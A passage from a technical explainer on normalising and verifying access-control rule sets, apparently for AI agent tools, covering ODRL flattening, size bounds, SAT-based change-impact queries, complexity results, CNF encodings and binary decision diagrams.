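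At this length, the flat list also loses the ease of review that made flat rules attractive. In the original rule set, a reviewer can confirm in one place that nobody gets a refund on an untracked gift-card purchase from a new account. In the flat list, she would have to check that each of the 59,049 rules excludes that case.

### Normalising ODRL policies

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a standard language for stating how people may use data and digital works. An ODRL policy contains permissions, prohibitions and obligations, and the first two correspond to permit and deny rules. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) flattens permissions and prohibitions into a list of permissions that never overlap. The method assumes default deny and deny-overrides.

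The first step, regularising the constraints, joins all the constraints of a rule with AND and rewrites numeric comparisons to use only `=`, `<` and `>`. For example, `amount <= 500` becomes `amount < 500 OR amount = 500`. For values without an order, such as names, "not equal" can stay.

The second step expands the result to DNF and makes each term a separate rule. R1 becomes two permissions, one for an owner's refund below 500 and one for a refund of exactly 500.

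Even after expansion, two policies cannot be compared one pair of rules at a time. Salas and colleagues give an example with ages. One rule covers people over 18 and up to 33, or over 33 and under 65. Another covers people over 21 and under 45, all of whom the first rule also covers. But expansion splits the first rule into three pieces: between 18 and 33, exactly 33, and between 33 and 65. No single piece covers everyone in the second rule, so a tool would have to test combinations of pieces.

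The third step therefore cuts every numeric interval at every number that appears in either policy. The second rule splits into the pieces 21 to 33, exactly 33, and 33 to 45, all of which are also pieces of the first rule. The method can then check *containment*, meaning that one rule set permits everything another permits, by searching for identical rules. For this to work, it must also split each rule on attributes that the rule doesn't restrict. A permission with no age condition becomes one permission for each piece of the age range.

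The fourth step cancels prohibitions. Suppose Alice may analyse health data, but a prohibition excludes data collected before 1 January 2010. The third step splits her permission into three, for data collected before, on and after that date. The "before" permission covers exactly what the prohibition forbids, so the method deletes both. The two remaining permissions have the same effect as the original permission and prohibition.

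Applied to R1 to R3, with ownership, approval and freezes as yes-or-no attributes, the method works out as follows:

- R1 requires ownership and has two pieces for the amount. Each comes in versions with and without approval and with and without a freeze, which makes eight permissions.
- R2 requires approval and covers three pieces for the amount (below 500, exactly 500 and above 500). Each comes in versions with and without ownership and with and without a freeze, which makes twelve.
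- Four permissions appear in both lists, so there are sixteen different ones. Half of them concern frozen accounts, and R3 cancels these.

Eight permissions remain, whereas the plain DNF has two terms. The longer list is the price of having no overlaps.

Obligations can't be split in the same way. A request needs only one matching permission, so splitting a permission into three changes nothing, but a policy requires people to fulfil every obligation in it. Suppose someone must pay more than 10 euros and the number 20 appears elsewhere in the policy. Splitting would create separate obligations to pay between 10 and 20 euros, to pay exactly 20, and to pay more than 20, so one payment would no longer be enough. Salas and colleagues therefore leave obligations as they are.

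They also exclude constraints on sets and on membership of a class, such as "Jane is a researcher", because their meaning depends on further assumptions. In *Denotational Semantics for ODRL*, Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026) handle such constraints without splitting them. They map each constraint to the set of concepts that satisfy it, according to a separate knowledge base, and intersect these sets to find conflicts. If the knowledge base is incomplete, the answer can be "unknown". Two independent reasoning programs, one of them an SMT solver, agreed on all 154 verdicts in the paper's tests.

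### How large the normalised policy can get

Salas and colleagues derive separate bounds for the expansion and for the splitting. The expansion bound applies to a rule written as an AND of ORs, with n simple constraints in total and k in each OR, so there are n/k ORs. In the worst case, the first step replaces each constraint with two, as it does with `amount <= 500`, so each OR then has 2k options. Multiplying out gives `(2k)^(n/k)` rules.

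The paper says this is largest when k equals e, about 2.72, but that is a slip. The logarithm of the expression is (n/k) × ln(2k), which peaks where 2k = e, so k is about 1.36. Since k has to be a whole number, the candidates are the values on either side:

| k | Number of rules |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2ⁿ |
| 2 | 4^(n/2) = 2ⁿ |
| 3 | 6^(n/3), about 1.82ⁿ |

The published bound of 2ⁿ rules from n constraints is therefore correct. This growth is surprising when k = 1, because such a rule contains no OR. For example, a single permit rule might set "at most" limits on twenty different attributes. In plain DNF it stays one rule, but the method splits each limit into "less than" and "equal to", which produces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rules.

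The bound for splitting depends on the number of thresholds in the policies. If an attribute has v thresholds, they cut its range into v + 1 open intervals and v single points, or 2v + 1 pieces. A rule that doesn't restrict any of the attributes splits into every combination of pieces, so the bound is the product of (2v + 1) over all attributes. Six attributes with four thresholds each give 9⁶ = 531,441 rules. Even the shortest rule in a policy, such as "supervisors may issue any refund", can split into this many rules if the policy it is compared with contains all the thresholds.

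In the paper's formula, this growth is polynomial in the number of values, with degree equal to the number of attributes, although it is described as linear in the abstract. With six attributes, going from four thresholds per attribute to eight raises the bound about 45-fold, to 17⁶ = 24,137,569 rules.

Part of this growth comes from treating each threshold as a separate piece. If every rule that mentions amounts uses "at most" or its negation, each threshold can belong to the piece below it, so v thresholds need only v + 1 pieces. The example with six attributes would then have 5⁶ = 15,625 rules, but the count would still grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

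In the best case, every constraint is an equality and both rules mention the same attributes, so the method splits nothing. The total grows linearly with the number of rules, but exponentially with the number of constraints in a single rule and the number of attributes in the comparison. Salas and colleagues provide a prototype that can normalise and compare policies, along with a few example policies, but leave performance experiments to future work. Their results therefore establish that the output is correct and how large it can become, but not how large it usually is.

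### When the growth does not happen

Many rule sets stay far below these bounds. Removing a deny rule with one condition, such as R3, adds a literal to each permit rule but no new rules. R4 has two conditions, so removing it turns one permit rule for email into two. A few longer deny rules are manageable too. Darwiche and Marquis note that combining two DNFs with AND takes only polynomial time, since a list of s terms and a list of t terms give at most s × t terms. Removing two deny rules with three conditions each therefore turns one permit rule into at most nine. The count becomes exponential only when the number of deny rules with several conditions keeps growing. Rules about sequences can also need many monitor states, which is a separate kind of growth.

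Deny rules for different tools don't multiply with each other either. A deny rule for emails can never match a refund, so it can be left out when rewriting the refund rules. Suppose a company has twenty tools, each with one permit rule and five deny rules. Every deny rule has three conditions besides the name of the tool. Rewriting the policy with only permit rules gives at most 3⁵ = 243 rules per tool, or 4,860 altogether. If all hundred deny rules applied to the same tool, the bound would be 3¹⁰⁰, a number with 48 digits.

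Shared conditions can shrink the list much further. Suppose ten deny rules each block refunds that have no supervisor's approval and show one particular warning sign. With twenty separate conditions, ten such rules would produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 permit rules. Here the negated formula is

`(approved OR NOT sign1) AND ... AND (approved OR NOT sign10)`

and it simplifies to two terms: `approved`, or none of the ten signs. The simplification relies on *absorption*, the law that `A OR (A AND B)` equals `A`. Any term that contains `approved` along with other literals is redundant next to the term `approved` alone.

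Thresholds on one attribute have a similar effect. Suppose ten deny rules set different refund limits for ten categories of goods, and one order can contain goods from several categories. A refund within the lowest limit is always acceptable. A refund within the second-lowest limit is acceptable if the order contains nothing from the strictest category, and so on up the scale. Eleven permit rules cover every acceptable refund, compared with 1,024 if the conditions were unrelated. This reduction applies to plain DNF, but the ODRL method would split every permission on all ten categories, leaving 4,093 non-overlapping permissions for the same rules.

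The number of distinct conditions also limits the length of the list, since a policy over m yes-or-no conditions never needs more than 2ᵐ⁻¹ terms. Each combination of values for the first m − 1 conditions needs at most one term, because the last condition must be true, must be false or makes no difference. If the fraud team's ten deny rules used only twelve different conditions, removing those rules would leave at most 2,048 versions of the permit rule.

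But sharing does not always prevent exponential growth. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) proves that for some lists of rules with at most two conditions each, the negation of a list of size s has size at least 2^(cs) even in DNNF, where c is a fixed positive constant. DNNF is a nested form that includes DNF and requires only that the parts of each AND have no conditions in common. If no two rules shared a condition, the negated list would already meet this requirement and stay short. The difficult lists must therefore use the same conditions in several rules, in a pattern that absorption can't simplify. The theorem gives no value for c, so it doesn't show how long a list has to be before this growth matters in practice.

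The practical way to find out how much a particular rule set will grow is to expand it. In the example with ten warning signs, a program that multiplies out all the brackets first builds 1,024 terms and then deletes 1,022 of them, while one that applies absorption after each bracket never keeps more than two. The program can also count the terms as it goes and stop at a limit, such as 10,000 rules, in which case the engineer keeps the original rule set.

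## What can be asked of a rule set, and how hard the answers are

An engineer rarely needs the flat list itself. She usually has a question about the rule set, such as whether an edit allows refunds that the old rules blocked. A solver can answer it from the rules as written if she can state the question as a formula.

### Questions as queries

`P` is the OR of all permit conditions, and `D` is the OR of all deny conditions. The rule set permits exactly the requests that satisfy `P AND NOT D`. For refunds, `P` is `(owns AND small) OR approved`, and `D` is `frozen`. In the table, `r` is a permit rule, `d` is a deny rule, and `P_rest` is the OR of all permit rules except `r`. The names `old` and `new` stand for the complete formulas before and after an edit.

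| Question | Query | The answer is yes if the query is |
|---|---|---|
| Can `r` ever fire? | `r` | satisfiable |
| Does `r` ever get a request through? | `r AND NOT D` | satisfiable |
| Do `r` and `d` conflict? | `r AND d` | satisfiable |
| Is `r` redundant? | `r AND NOT P_rest AND NOT D` | unsatisfiable |
| Does some rule match every request? | `NOT P AND NOT D` | unsatisfiable |
| Does the new rule set permit anything the old one denied? | `new AND NOT old` | satisfiable |
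| Are the two rule sets equivalent? | `(new AND NOT old) OR (old AND NOT new)` | unsatisfiable |

To find out how many requests a rule set permits, a program counts the solutions of `P AND NOT D`.

A rule can match requests without affecting any decision. AWS's permit for gold customers' refunds below 100 matches many requests, but a deny rule overrides it on all of them. The query `r AND NOT D` catches this fault because it checks whether the permit matches any request that no deny rule matches. The query `r` misses it because it checks only whether the permit matches any request.

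R1 and R3 conflict, because a small refund to the owner of a frozen account satisfies `owns AND small AND frozen`. This conflict is harmless because R3 exists to override the permits, but a reviewer has to check each conflict to see whether it is a mistake.

A rule can be redundant because several other rules together cover every case it matches, even if none of them does so alone. Suppose the permit rules are `owns AND small`, `NOT owns AND approved`, and `small AND approved`. The third is redundant because a small, approved refund matches the first rule if the caller owns the order and the second if she doesn't.

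Under default deny, every request gets a decision, so the coverage question is whether a rule or the default produced it. A case that no rule covers may be one the author forgot. Of the sixteen refund cases, the rules permit five and R3 denies eight. The default denies the other three, in which the account is active, nobody approved the refund, and the caller doesn't own the order, wants more than 500, or both.

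Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016), in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*, call a policy *complete* if it applies to every request. In their example, a patient's consent policy is incomplete because no rule applies when a pharmacist tries to write a prescription. Adding a catch-all denial makes it complete. Their definition accepts an evaluation error as a result, so a complete policy can still fail to give a usable answer.

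A query can also fix some facts and leave others open. Suppose the enforcement point has confirmed that the caller owns the order and wants a refund of 320, but the account database is down. Both `owns AND small AND refund_ok` and `owns AND small AND NOT refund_ok` are satisfiable, so the decision depends on the missing facts. Margheri and colleagues distinguish what a request *may* evaluate to if further attributes are added from what it *must* evaluate to whichever attributes are added. They recommend checking both, because an attacker could exploit attributes whose effect the policy's author did not expect.

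### An "and" that becomes an "or"

Suppose an engineer edits R1 so that it permits a refund if the caller owns the order *or* the amount is at most 500:

```
old = ((owns AND small) OR approved) AND NOT frozen
new = (owns OR small OR approved) AND NOT frozen
```

The change query is `new AND NOT old`. Any solution must have `frozen` false, because `new` requires it. On an unfrozen account, `old` is false only if `approved` is false and at least one of `owns` and `small` is false. With `approved` false, `new` requires at least one of those two to be true. The solutions are therefore the unapproved refunds on unfrozen accounts where exactly one of `owns` and `small` is true.

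A solver might return the solution in which only `owns` is true. With an amount filled in, this solution describes an owner who asks for 600 on an unfrozen account without approval. The old rules denied this request, and the new ones permit it.

This answer shows that the edit widened the rules, but not by how much. To find out, the engineer excludes that case and runs the query again. The solver now returns the case in which only `small` is true, such as a request for 50 on a stranger's order. This is arguably the worse mistake, and she would have missed it if she had stopped at the first answer. A third run finds no more cases, so the edit raises the number of permitted cases from five to seven.

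The reverse query, `old AND NOT new`, is unsatisfiable, so no customer loses a refund that the old rules allowed. That makes the mistake hard to notice in use. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) notes that a system that grants too much access behaves normally and nobody complains. It reports that Capital One discovered, four months after the initial misconfiguration, a breach affecting more than 100 million people.

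*Change-impact analysis* examines edits for unintended consequences. It takes less preparation than most verification, which, as Shen notes, requires developers or administrators to write down their security goals, because the old rule set serves as the specification. However, it cannot reveal a fault that both versions share. For example, if R2 should have required ownership but doesn't in either version, comparing them will not show the error.

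### Fast checks and hard ones

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the worst-case solving time grows with the length of the input. Growth is *polynomial* if some fixed power of the length bounds it. A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in *coNP* if every "no" answer does. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying combination of values proves a "yes" answer. Equivalence is in coNP because one request on which two rule sets disagree proves that they are not equivalent.

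A *reduction* is an efficient translation of one problem into another. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most researchers believe none exists.

Evaluating one request is fast, because the enforcement point fills in the values and works through the formula once. Testing whether two purely conjunctive rules overlap is also fast, because it only requires checking whether one rule requires a condition that the other negates. Comparing each of 1,000 permit rules with each of 1,000 deny rules takes a million of these short checks.

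The hard questions concern a whole rule set at once. Even deciding whether a rule set permits anything is NP-complete, by a reduction from CNF satisfiability. The reduction starts with the rule `permit if true` and, for each clause of the CNF, adds a deny rule that matches when the clause fails. For example, the clause `a OR NOT b` becomes `deny if NOT a AND b`. The rule set permits a request exactly when the request satisfies every clause, so it permits something exactly when the CNF is satisfiable.

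Redundancy, coverage, containment and equivalence are coNP-complete, by reduction from DNF tautology. A *tautology* is a formula that is true for every combination of values. Deciding whether a DNF is a tautology is coNP-complete because its negation is a CNF, and the DNF is a tautology exactly when that CNF has no solution. Given any DNF, turn each term into a permit rule. Then each of these statements is true exactly when the DNF is a tautology:

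- The list covers every request.
- Adding `permit if true` to the list would be redundant.
- The list contains the rule set whose only rule is `permit if true`.
- The list is equivalent to that rule set.

A fast method for any of these questions would therefore also solve DNF tautology fast. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for wildcard patterns, checking whether the remaining deny patterns cover a deleted one takes polynomial time with one kind of wildcard and is coNP-hard with two or more.

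These Boolean reductions depend on negated conditions. Suppose instead that every rule uses only plain conditions and that any combination of conditions can occur. Then a program can answer the change question quickly, even with deny rules, by trying a limited set of test requests:

- For each new permit rule, it tries the request in which only that rule's conditions are true.
- For each pair of a new permit rule and an old deny rule, it tries the request in which only the conditions of those two rules are true.

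If the new rules permit none of the test requests that the old rules deny, they permit no other request that the old rules deny either. Any request that the new rules permit and the old rules deny matches some new permit rule. The old rules deny it either because an old deny rule matches or because no old permit rule does. Making every condition false except those of the new permit rule and, if one matches, the old deny rule turns it into one of the test requests. With fewer true conditions, no rule can start to match, so the new rules still permit the request and the old ones still deny it.

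The edited R1 is equivalent to two permit rules, `owns` and `small`. Together with `approved` and the old deny rule `frozen`, they give six test requests. The change shows up in two of these, the one where only `owns` is true and the one where only `small` is true.

### Moving a policy to another system

A company that changes systems needs to know whether the new rule language can express its policy. Masoumzadeh and colleagues call this question *convertibility*. Suppose the old system has only permit rules but allows negation, while the new one has default deny and deny-overrides without negation. The new system can express only convex sets, so the policy converts exactly when its permitted minterms form a convex set. Two permitted minterms with a denied one between them are enough to prove that the set is not convex, so convertibility is in coNP.

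Masoumzadeh and colleagues show that it is also coNP-hard, using a construction that amounts to adding the two permit rules of the returns policy to an arbitrary DNF. The DNF mentions neither `collected` nor `arrived`, and each of its terms becomes another permit rule. If the DNF is a tautology, the rules permit everything, so the permitted set is convex. If some combination of values makes the DNF false, only the two returns rules can permit a request with that combination. They permit "neither" and "both" but not "collected only", so the set is not convex. Similar reductions give the same result for the other three combinations of default and conflict rule without negation.

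Conversion between languages without negation is easier. A rule set with default deny and deny-overrides converts to default deny with permit-overrides exactly when it permits the request with every condition true, or permits nothing. For conversion to default permit with deny-overrides, the test uses the request with every condition false instead. For conversion to default permit with permit-overrides, passing either test is enough. A program can quickly check whether such a rule set permits nothing. This happens when every permit rule includes all the conditions of some deny rule. The refund policy fails all these tests.

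Masoumzadeh and colleagues also list conversion from first-applicable rules as coNP-complete, arguing that these rules can express the same policies as permit rules with negation. That doesn't follow, because complexity depends on the length of the input, and the same policy can be short in one language and long in another. Their first-applicable model has no negated conditions, and a polynomial-time test exists for such lists.

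In any gap in a first-applicable list, a permit rule decides the lowest request, an earlier deny rule decides the middle one, and a still earlier permit rule decides the highest. For each such triple of rules, the program tries three requests. In the lowest request, only the conditions of the later permit rule are true. The middle request adds the conditions of the deny rule, and the highest adds those of the earlier permit rule. All other conditions can be false, because making them false can't cause an earlier rule to match. In the four-rule version of the returns policy, the rules `permit if true`, `deny if collected` and `permit if collected AND arrived` give the requests "neither", "collected only" and "both", which show the gap. Similar tests work for the other three targets.

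### Counting permitted requests

The class *#P* (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems that ask how many solutions exist, where a program can check each proposed solution quickly. Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, proved that computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones is complete for this class. If the table records which of n people can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a different job that they can do. A program can quickly determine whether such an assignment exists, but counting them is #P-complete.

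For a flat list of permit rules, it is also easy to check whether anything is permitted but hard to count what is. The list permits something as long as at least one rule doesn't contradict itself. Counting what it permits is #P-complete, by a reduction from counting the solutions of a CNF. The reduction turns each clause into a permit rule that matches when the clause is false. The list then permits exactly the combinations that violate the CNF, so subtracting their number from 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, gives the number of solutions. Counting remains #P-complete even without negation and with only two conditions per rule.

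Estimating the count is easier than computing it exactly. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) uses a known randomised method that very probably estimates the count to within a constant factor, given a way to solve NP problems. In practice, a SAT solver can solve those problems. But even an exact count gives every combination equal weight, though the two cases that the edit to R1 added might account for thousands of real requests a day or for none.

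### Finding the shortest list

Finding the smallest DNF is thought to be harder still. Checking that a proposed short list is equivalent to the original is already coNP-complete, and here the program must also find the list. Christopher Umans proved in 1998 that the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class thought to be larger than NP and coNP, whose questions have the form "is there a short object that passes a test in every case?" The journal version of his work is *The minimum equivalent DNF problem and shortest implicants* (2001).

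Even approximating the fewest possible terms is hard. For a DNF of size n, Dick and Umans prove that getting within a factor of nearly n^(1/3) of the minimum is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. If the program may only choose among the existing terms, the factor is nearly n^(1/2). When n is one million, n^(1/3) is 100 and n^(1/2) is 1,000, but the theorems describe growth and do not predict the result for any particular list.

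Nested formulas are no easier to minimise. In *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization* (2008), Buchfuhrer and Umans proved the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete under a type of reduction that may call a solver for it repeatedly. In *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (2026), Jaakkola gives a reduction that needs only one translation, and credits a language model with discovering the proof.

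A company can tidy its rules by having a program test each one in turn and delete it if it is redundant. This takes one solver query per rule and leaves no redundant rules, but the resulting list may not be the shortest. For example, an agent may open an investigation when three systems disagree about whether a parcel arrived. Let `a`, `b` and `c` each be true when the corresponding system reports an arrival. Six permit rules cover every way in which one system can report an arrival that another does not. Three of them are enough: `a AND NOT b`, `b AND NOT c`, and `c AND NOT a`. But a program that starts by deleting `b AND NOT c` and `c AND NOT b` ends with four rules, none of them redundant.

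If the rules don't use negation, the order of deletion doesn't matter. Rules without negation define a monotone function, and *On converting CNF to DNF* notes that the smallest DNF of such a function consists of all its prime implicants. So the program only has to delete duplicates and every rule that contains all the conditions of another.

### Why hard questions often get quick answers

A hardness result means that, if the usual conjectures are true, no method is fast on every input. A method can still be fast on every rule set that companies actually write. For example, the reduction from CNF produces a rule that permits everything, followed by a long series of deny rules that encode the formula, and few companies would write a refund policy that way.

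Real rule sets are often small or regular enough to avoid the worst case. If the rules for one tool use twelve yes-or-no conditions, a program can try all 4,096 combinations. If there are hundreds of conditions but the rules negate only five, the program can fix the values of those five, which leaves no negated conditions in the rules, and then run the quick change test. Repeating this for all 32 combinations of the five values gives the complete answer.

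Minimisation is often manageable too. *The complexity of formula minimization* reports that engineers in logic synthesis, the automated design of circuits, routinely use heuristics to handle fairly large instances. These heuristics may not find the shortest formula, but a company can still use a rule list that is shorter than the original.

The hardness results mean a solver may time out on some rule sets. An engineer should then treat the check as failed and hold back the edit, because a timeout does not show that the rules are safe.

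### Properties that hold vacuously

Most properties have the form "if a request meets this condition, then the rule set does that". The solver looks for a request that satisfies the "if" part and breaks the "then" part. If no request can satisfy the "if" part, the search finds no violation, and the property holds *vacuously*. For example, an engineer might check that every refund to a customer whose tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum" has a supervisor's approval. No customer has two tiers, so the check passes even though R1 requires no approval. She can catch this by running a separate query to check that the "if" part is satisfiable.

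A rule set that permits nothing passes every check that only forbids things. It also passes the change check, because it permits nothing that the old rules denied. The structural comparisons of Margheri and colleagues have the same weakness. They say one policy covers another if it gives the same decision wherever the other permits or denies, so every policy covers one that never permits or denies anything. The engineer can guard against this by adding checks that particular requests are permitted, such as the owner's refund of 320.

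Even those checks can miss a problem that arises over several calls. In Yu and colleagues' study, for example, the authentication rule also blocked the tools for authenticating. A solver that treats `authenticated` as a fact that may be true or false will find permitted refunds, even though no conversation could reach one. To detect this, a checker has to track how each call changes the facts for the next.

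## Compact encodings of rules

Most SAT solvers accept only CNF, so a program has to translate each query into CNF first. Multiplying out the brackets can make a query exponentially longer. Other translations barely lengthen it, but they add new variables, so the result is no longer equivalent to the original.

### Equivalent and equisatisfiable formulas

Two formulas are *equivalent* if they agree on every combination of values. They are *equisatisfiable* if both are satisfiable or neither is. Equisatisfiability is weaker. For example, `approved` and `frozen` are equisatisfiable because each is true of some request, but swapping one for the other in a refund policy would change the policy's meaning.

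Masina, Spallitta and Sebastiani (2023), in *On CNF Conversion for SAT and SMT Enumeration*, point out that the usual encodings have a stronger property. For any values of the original conditions, the original formula is true exactly when some choice of values for the new variables makes the encoding true. When a solver finds a solution of the encoding, the engineer can therefore delete the new variables from it and be left with a solution of her query.

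### The Tseitin encoding

Suppose a company has twenty permit rules for refunds, each with two conditions:

`(a1 AND b1) OR (a2 AND b2) OR ... OR (a20 AND b20)`

Any equivalent CNF over the same forty conditions needs at least 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 clauses. The *Tseitin encoding* avoids this by naming the parts of the formula:

1. Introduce a new variable for each rule, so that `t1` stands for `a1 AND b1`, `t2` for `a2 AND b2`, and so on.
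2. Define each name with three clauses. For `t1`, these are `NOT t1 OR a1`, `NOT t1 OR b1`, and `t1 OR NOT a1 OR NOT b1`. Together they make `t1` true exactly when `a1` and `b1` are both true.
3. Replace each rule in the formula with its name, which leaves the single clause `t1 OR t2 OR ... OR t20`.

The result has 20 new variables and 3 × 20 + 1 = 61 clauses. It contains 160 literals, compared with almost 21 million in the shortest equivalent CNF.

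For a nested formula, the program names the innermost parts first and then uses those names in the definitions of larger parts. Each part adds only a few short clauses, so the total length grows linearly with the formula. On a small formula, naming can increase the number of clauses. The refund policy has three clauses in plain CNF but five if the program names `owns AND small`.

Linear growth can still produce very large files. Jabbour, Sais and Salhi note in *Mining to Compact CNF Propositional Formulae* (2013) that some industrial formulas do not fit in memory, and that reading one can take longer than solving it. Their program looks for groups of literals that recur in many clauses and gives each group a name. If 50 clauses share five literals, naming the group replaces those 250 literals with 56, one in each of the 50 clauses and six in the clause that defines the name.

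Adding variables in this way does not shorten a DNF. Suppose a DNF has extra variables, and a request is permitted if some choice of their values makes the DNF true. Dropping every term that contradicts itself and deleting the extra variables from the rest gives an equivalent DNF over the original conditions, with no more terms. The earlier lower bounds on flat lists of permit rules therefore still hold. Names do help in a language like Rego, where the refund policy defined `eligible` separately and then used it in another rule, but a reviewer has to look up `eligible` to understand that rule.

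### Definitions in one direction

The query above needs only two of the three clauses that define each name. If the solver sets `t1` to true, the clauses `NOT t1 OR a1` and `NOT t1 OR b1` guarantee that the first rule matches. The third clause, `t1 OR NOT a1 OR NOT b1`, only prevents `t1` from being false when the rule matches. That case is acceptable here because a solution needs just one true name. Omitting the third clause for every name shrinks the encoding from 61 clauses to 41. Plaisted and Greenbaum published this variant in 1986.

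The *polarity* of a part of a formula determines which direction of implication the encoding must keep. Polarity is positive if the part is under an even number of negations and negative if the number is odd. The name must imply the part if the polarity is positive, and the part must imply the name if it is negative. A part that occurs with both polarities needs both implications.

In the change query `new AND NOT old`, the new permit rules have positive polarity and the old ones have negative polarity. Deny rules have the opposite polarity because each rule set negates them once. If a rule is the same in both versions and the program uses one name for it, that name needs a definition in both directions.

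### Negating the original formula

Many checks require a negation, and a common mistake is to negate the encoding instead of the original formula. Suppose an engineer encodes the refund policy, using `t` for `owns AND small`. The encoding consists of the three clauses that define `t`, plus `t OR approved` and `NOT frozen`. As a test, she asks the solver for a request that satisfies `refund_ok` and violates the encoding. No such request should exist, because she is comparing the policy with itself.

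The solver nevertheless returns the owner's refund of 320 on an active account, with `t` false. The policy permits this refund, but the wrong value of `t` makes the encoding false and its negation true. The solver therefore reports a change in the rules when only the value of `t` is wrong.

The remedy is to negate the original formula first and then encode the result. For the twenty permit rules, this is even simpler than the original task. Their negation is

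`(NOT a1 OR NOT b1) AND ... AND (NOT a20 OR NOT b20)`

which is already CNF, with twenty clauses and no new variables. A long list of permit rules therefore needs an encoding when the engineer is looking for a request that matches it, but not when she is looking for one that it misses.

With full Tseitin definitions, the program can also require that no rule matches by keeping the 60 defining clauses and replacing `t1 OR ... OR t20` with the twenty clauses `NOT t1` to `NOT t20`. This fails with the 41-clause encoding, because the solver can set every name to false even if all twenty rules match.

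These mistakes add false solutions but do not remove real ones. False solutions cause false alarms when the engineer searches for violations. They are more dangerous when she checks that a rule set permits something, because they can hide the fact that it permits nothing. In both cases, she can catch the error by evaluating the reported request against the original rules.

### Listing and counting solutions

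One counterexample shows that an edit changed the policy, but the engineer may want a list of all the changes. Some solvers can give *partial solutions*, which set a few conditions to true or false and leave the others open. A partial solution that leaves k conditions open covers 2ᵏ requests, so the list can be shorter when each solution sets fewer conditions.

Masina and colleagues show that the choice of encoding affects the length of this list. Their example has seven conditions and can be read as the following policy. An agent may close a complaint if two managers have approved it, or if the `verified` flag on file correctly records whether the customer's documents are complete. The documents are complete if the customer sent a passport or a bank card, and also a receipt or an order number.

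If there is no passport, no bank card and no flag, the flag agrees with the documents, and the agent may close the complaint. The other four conditions make no difference, so one partial solution covers all 16 combinations of their values. The three encodings handle this case differently:

- With the Tseitin encoding, the solver needs at least nine partial solutions. It has to give the right value to the name for "both managers approved", which takes three partial solutions, and to the name for "a receipt or an order number", which takes three more for each of those.
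- With one-directional definitions, it needs at least three. It can set the managers' name to false without checking the approvals. But the policy compares the documents with the flag, so "a receipt or an order number" occurs with both polarities and still needs the full definition.
- If the program first converts the formula to negation normal form, one partial solution is enough. The conversion separates each part from its negation, and each then gets its own name with a one-directional definition.

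Masina and colleagues prove that this last method always preserves short solutions, although a solver may still fail to find them. They tested it on random formulas, circuits and formulas with arithmetic, using solvers that try "false" first. On the random formulas, it reduced both the number of partial solutions and the running time by orders of magnitude. On a few circuits it took slightly longer, probably because it can double the number of names. It was slower throughout when the task was to find just one solution.

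Full Tseitin encoding is better for counting. Its definitions determine the value of every name, so each solution of the original formula corresponds to exactly one solution of the encoding. With one-directional definitions, the refund policy appears to have six permitted cases instead of five, because the counter counts the small, approved refund to the owner once with `t` true and once with `t` false. For the twenty permit rules, the count would be about 86 times too high. A counter can avoid this by ignoring the names, but according to Masina and colleagues, that makes current counters much slower.

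### Binary decision diagrams

A *binary decision diagram* (BDD) represents a policy as a series of tests. Each node tests one condition and has one arrow for "yes" and one for "no", and every path ends in "permit" or "deny". In an *ordered* BDD, all paths test the conditions in the same order, though a path may skip some. A program reduces the diagram by merging identical nodes and removing any test whose two arrows lead to the same place. The refund policy then needs only four tests:

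```
owns?      yes -> small?     no -> approved?
small?     yes -> frozen?    no -> approved?
approved?  yes -> frozen?    no -> deny
frozen?    yes -> deny       no -> permit
```

A full decision tree over four conditions would have fifteen tests. The diagram is smaller because several paths lead to the same `approved?` and `frozen?` nodes. It is equivalent to the original formula and has no extra variables.

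Earlier researchers had used similar graphs. Randal Bryant's *Graph-based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986) added restrictions on the order of the tests. With a fixed order, each policy has exactly one reduced diagram, a property called *canonicity*. To check whether two rule sets are equivalent, a program builds both diagrams and compares them. A rule set permits nothing exactly when its diagram consists only of "deny".

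A program can also count permitted requests by working upwards from the ends. Half of the combinations that reach `frozen?` lead to a permit. The share for `approved?` is half of that, or 1/4. The share for `small?` is 3/8, the average of 1/2 and 1/4, and the share for `owns?` is 5/16, the average of 3/8 and 1/4. The policy therefore permits five of the sixteen cases.

### The effect of variable order

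The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. For the twenty permit rules, a good order is `a1, b1, a2, b2` and so on. If a pair's rule matches, the answer is "permit"; otherwise, the diagram tests the next pair. Each pair needs two nodes, so the diagram has 42 nodes, including the two end nodes.

A bad order tests `a1` to `a20` and then `b1` to `b20`. The `a` conditions that are true determine which `b` conditions can lead to a permit, so each of the 1,048,576 combinations of `a` results needs a different continuation. The diagram has 2²¹ = 2,097,152 nodes, about 50,000 times as many as in the good order for the same policy.

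A sensible first order puts the conditions of each rule next to one another. This is difficult when rules share conditions, or when the engineer compares two rule sets that combine the same conditions differently. The usual way of comparing two diagrams requires both to have the same order, and one order may suit the old rules but not the new ones.

The BDD for parity is small in every order, because its nodes only track whether the count so far is even or odd. With twenty switches, it has 41 nodes, whereas the shortest flat permit list has 524,288 rules. For multiplication, however, the BDD for the middle bit of the product is exponential in size in every order, according to the lecture notes *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*. The notes report 40,563,945 nodes for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, growing by a factor of 2.86 with each additional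 bit. At that rate, 20-bit numbers, enough for amounts up to about 10,000 euros in cents, would need around 2.7 billion nodes. A BDD is therefore a poor fit for a rule that limits price times quantity, unless the application computes the total in advance, as it has to for Cedar.

### Margrave and change impact

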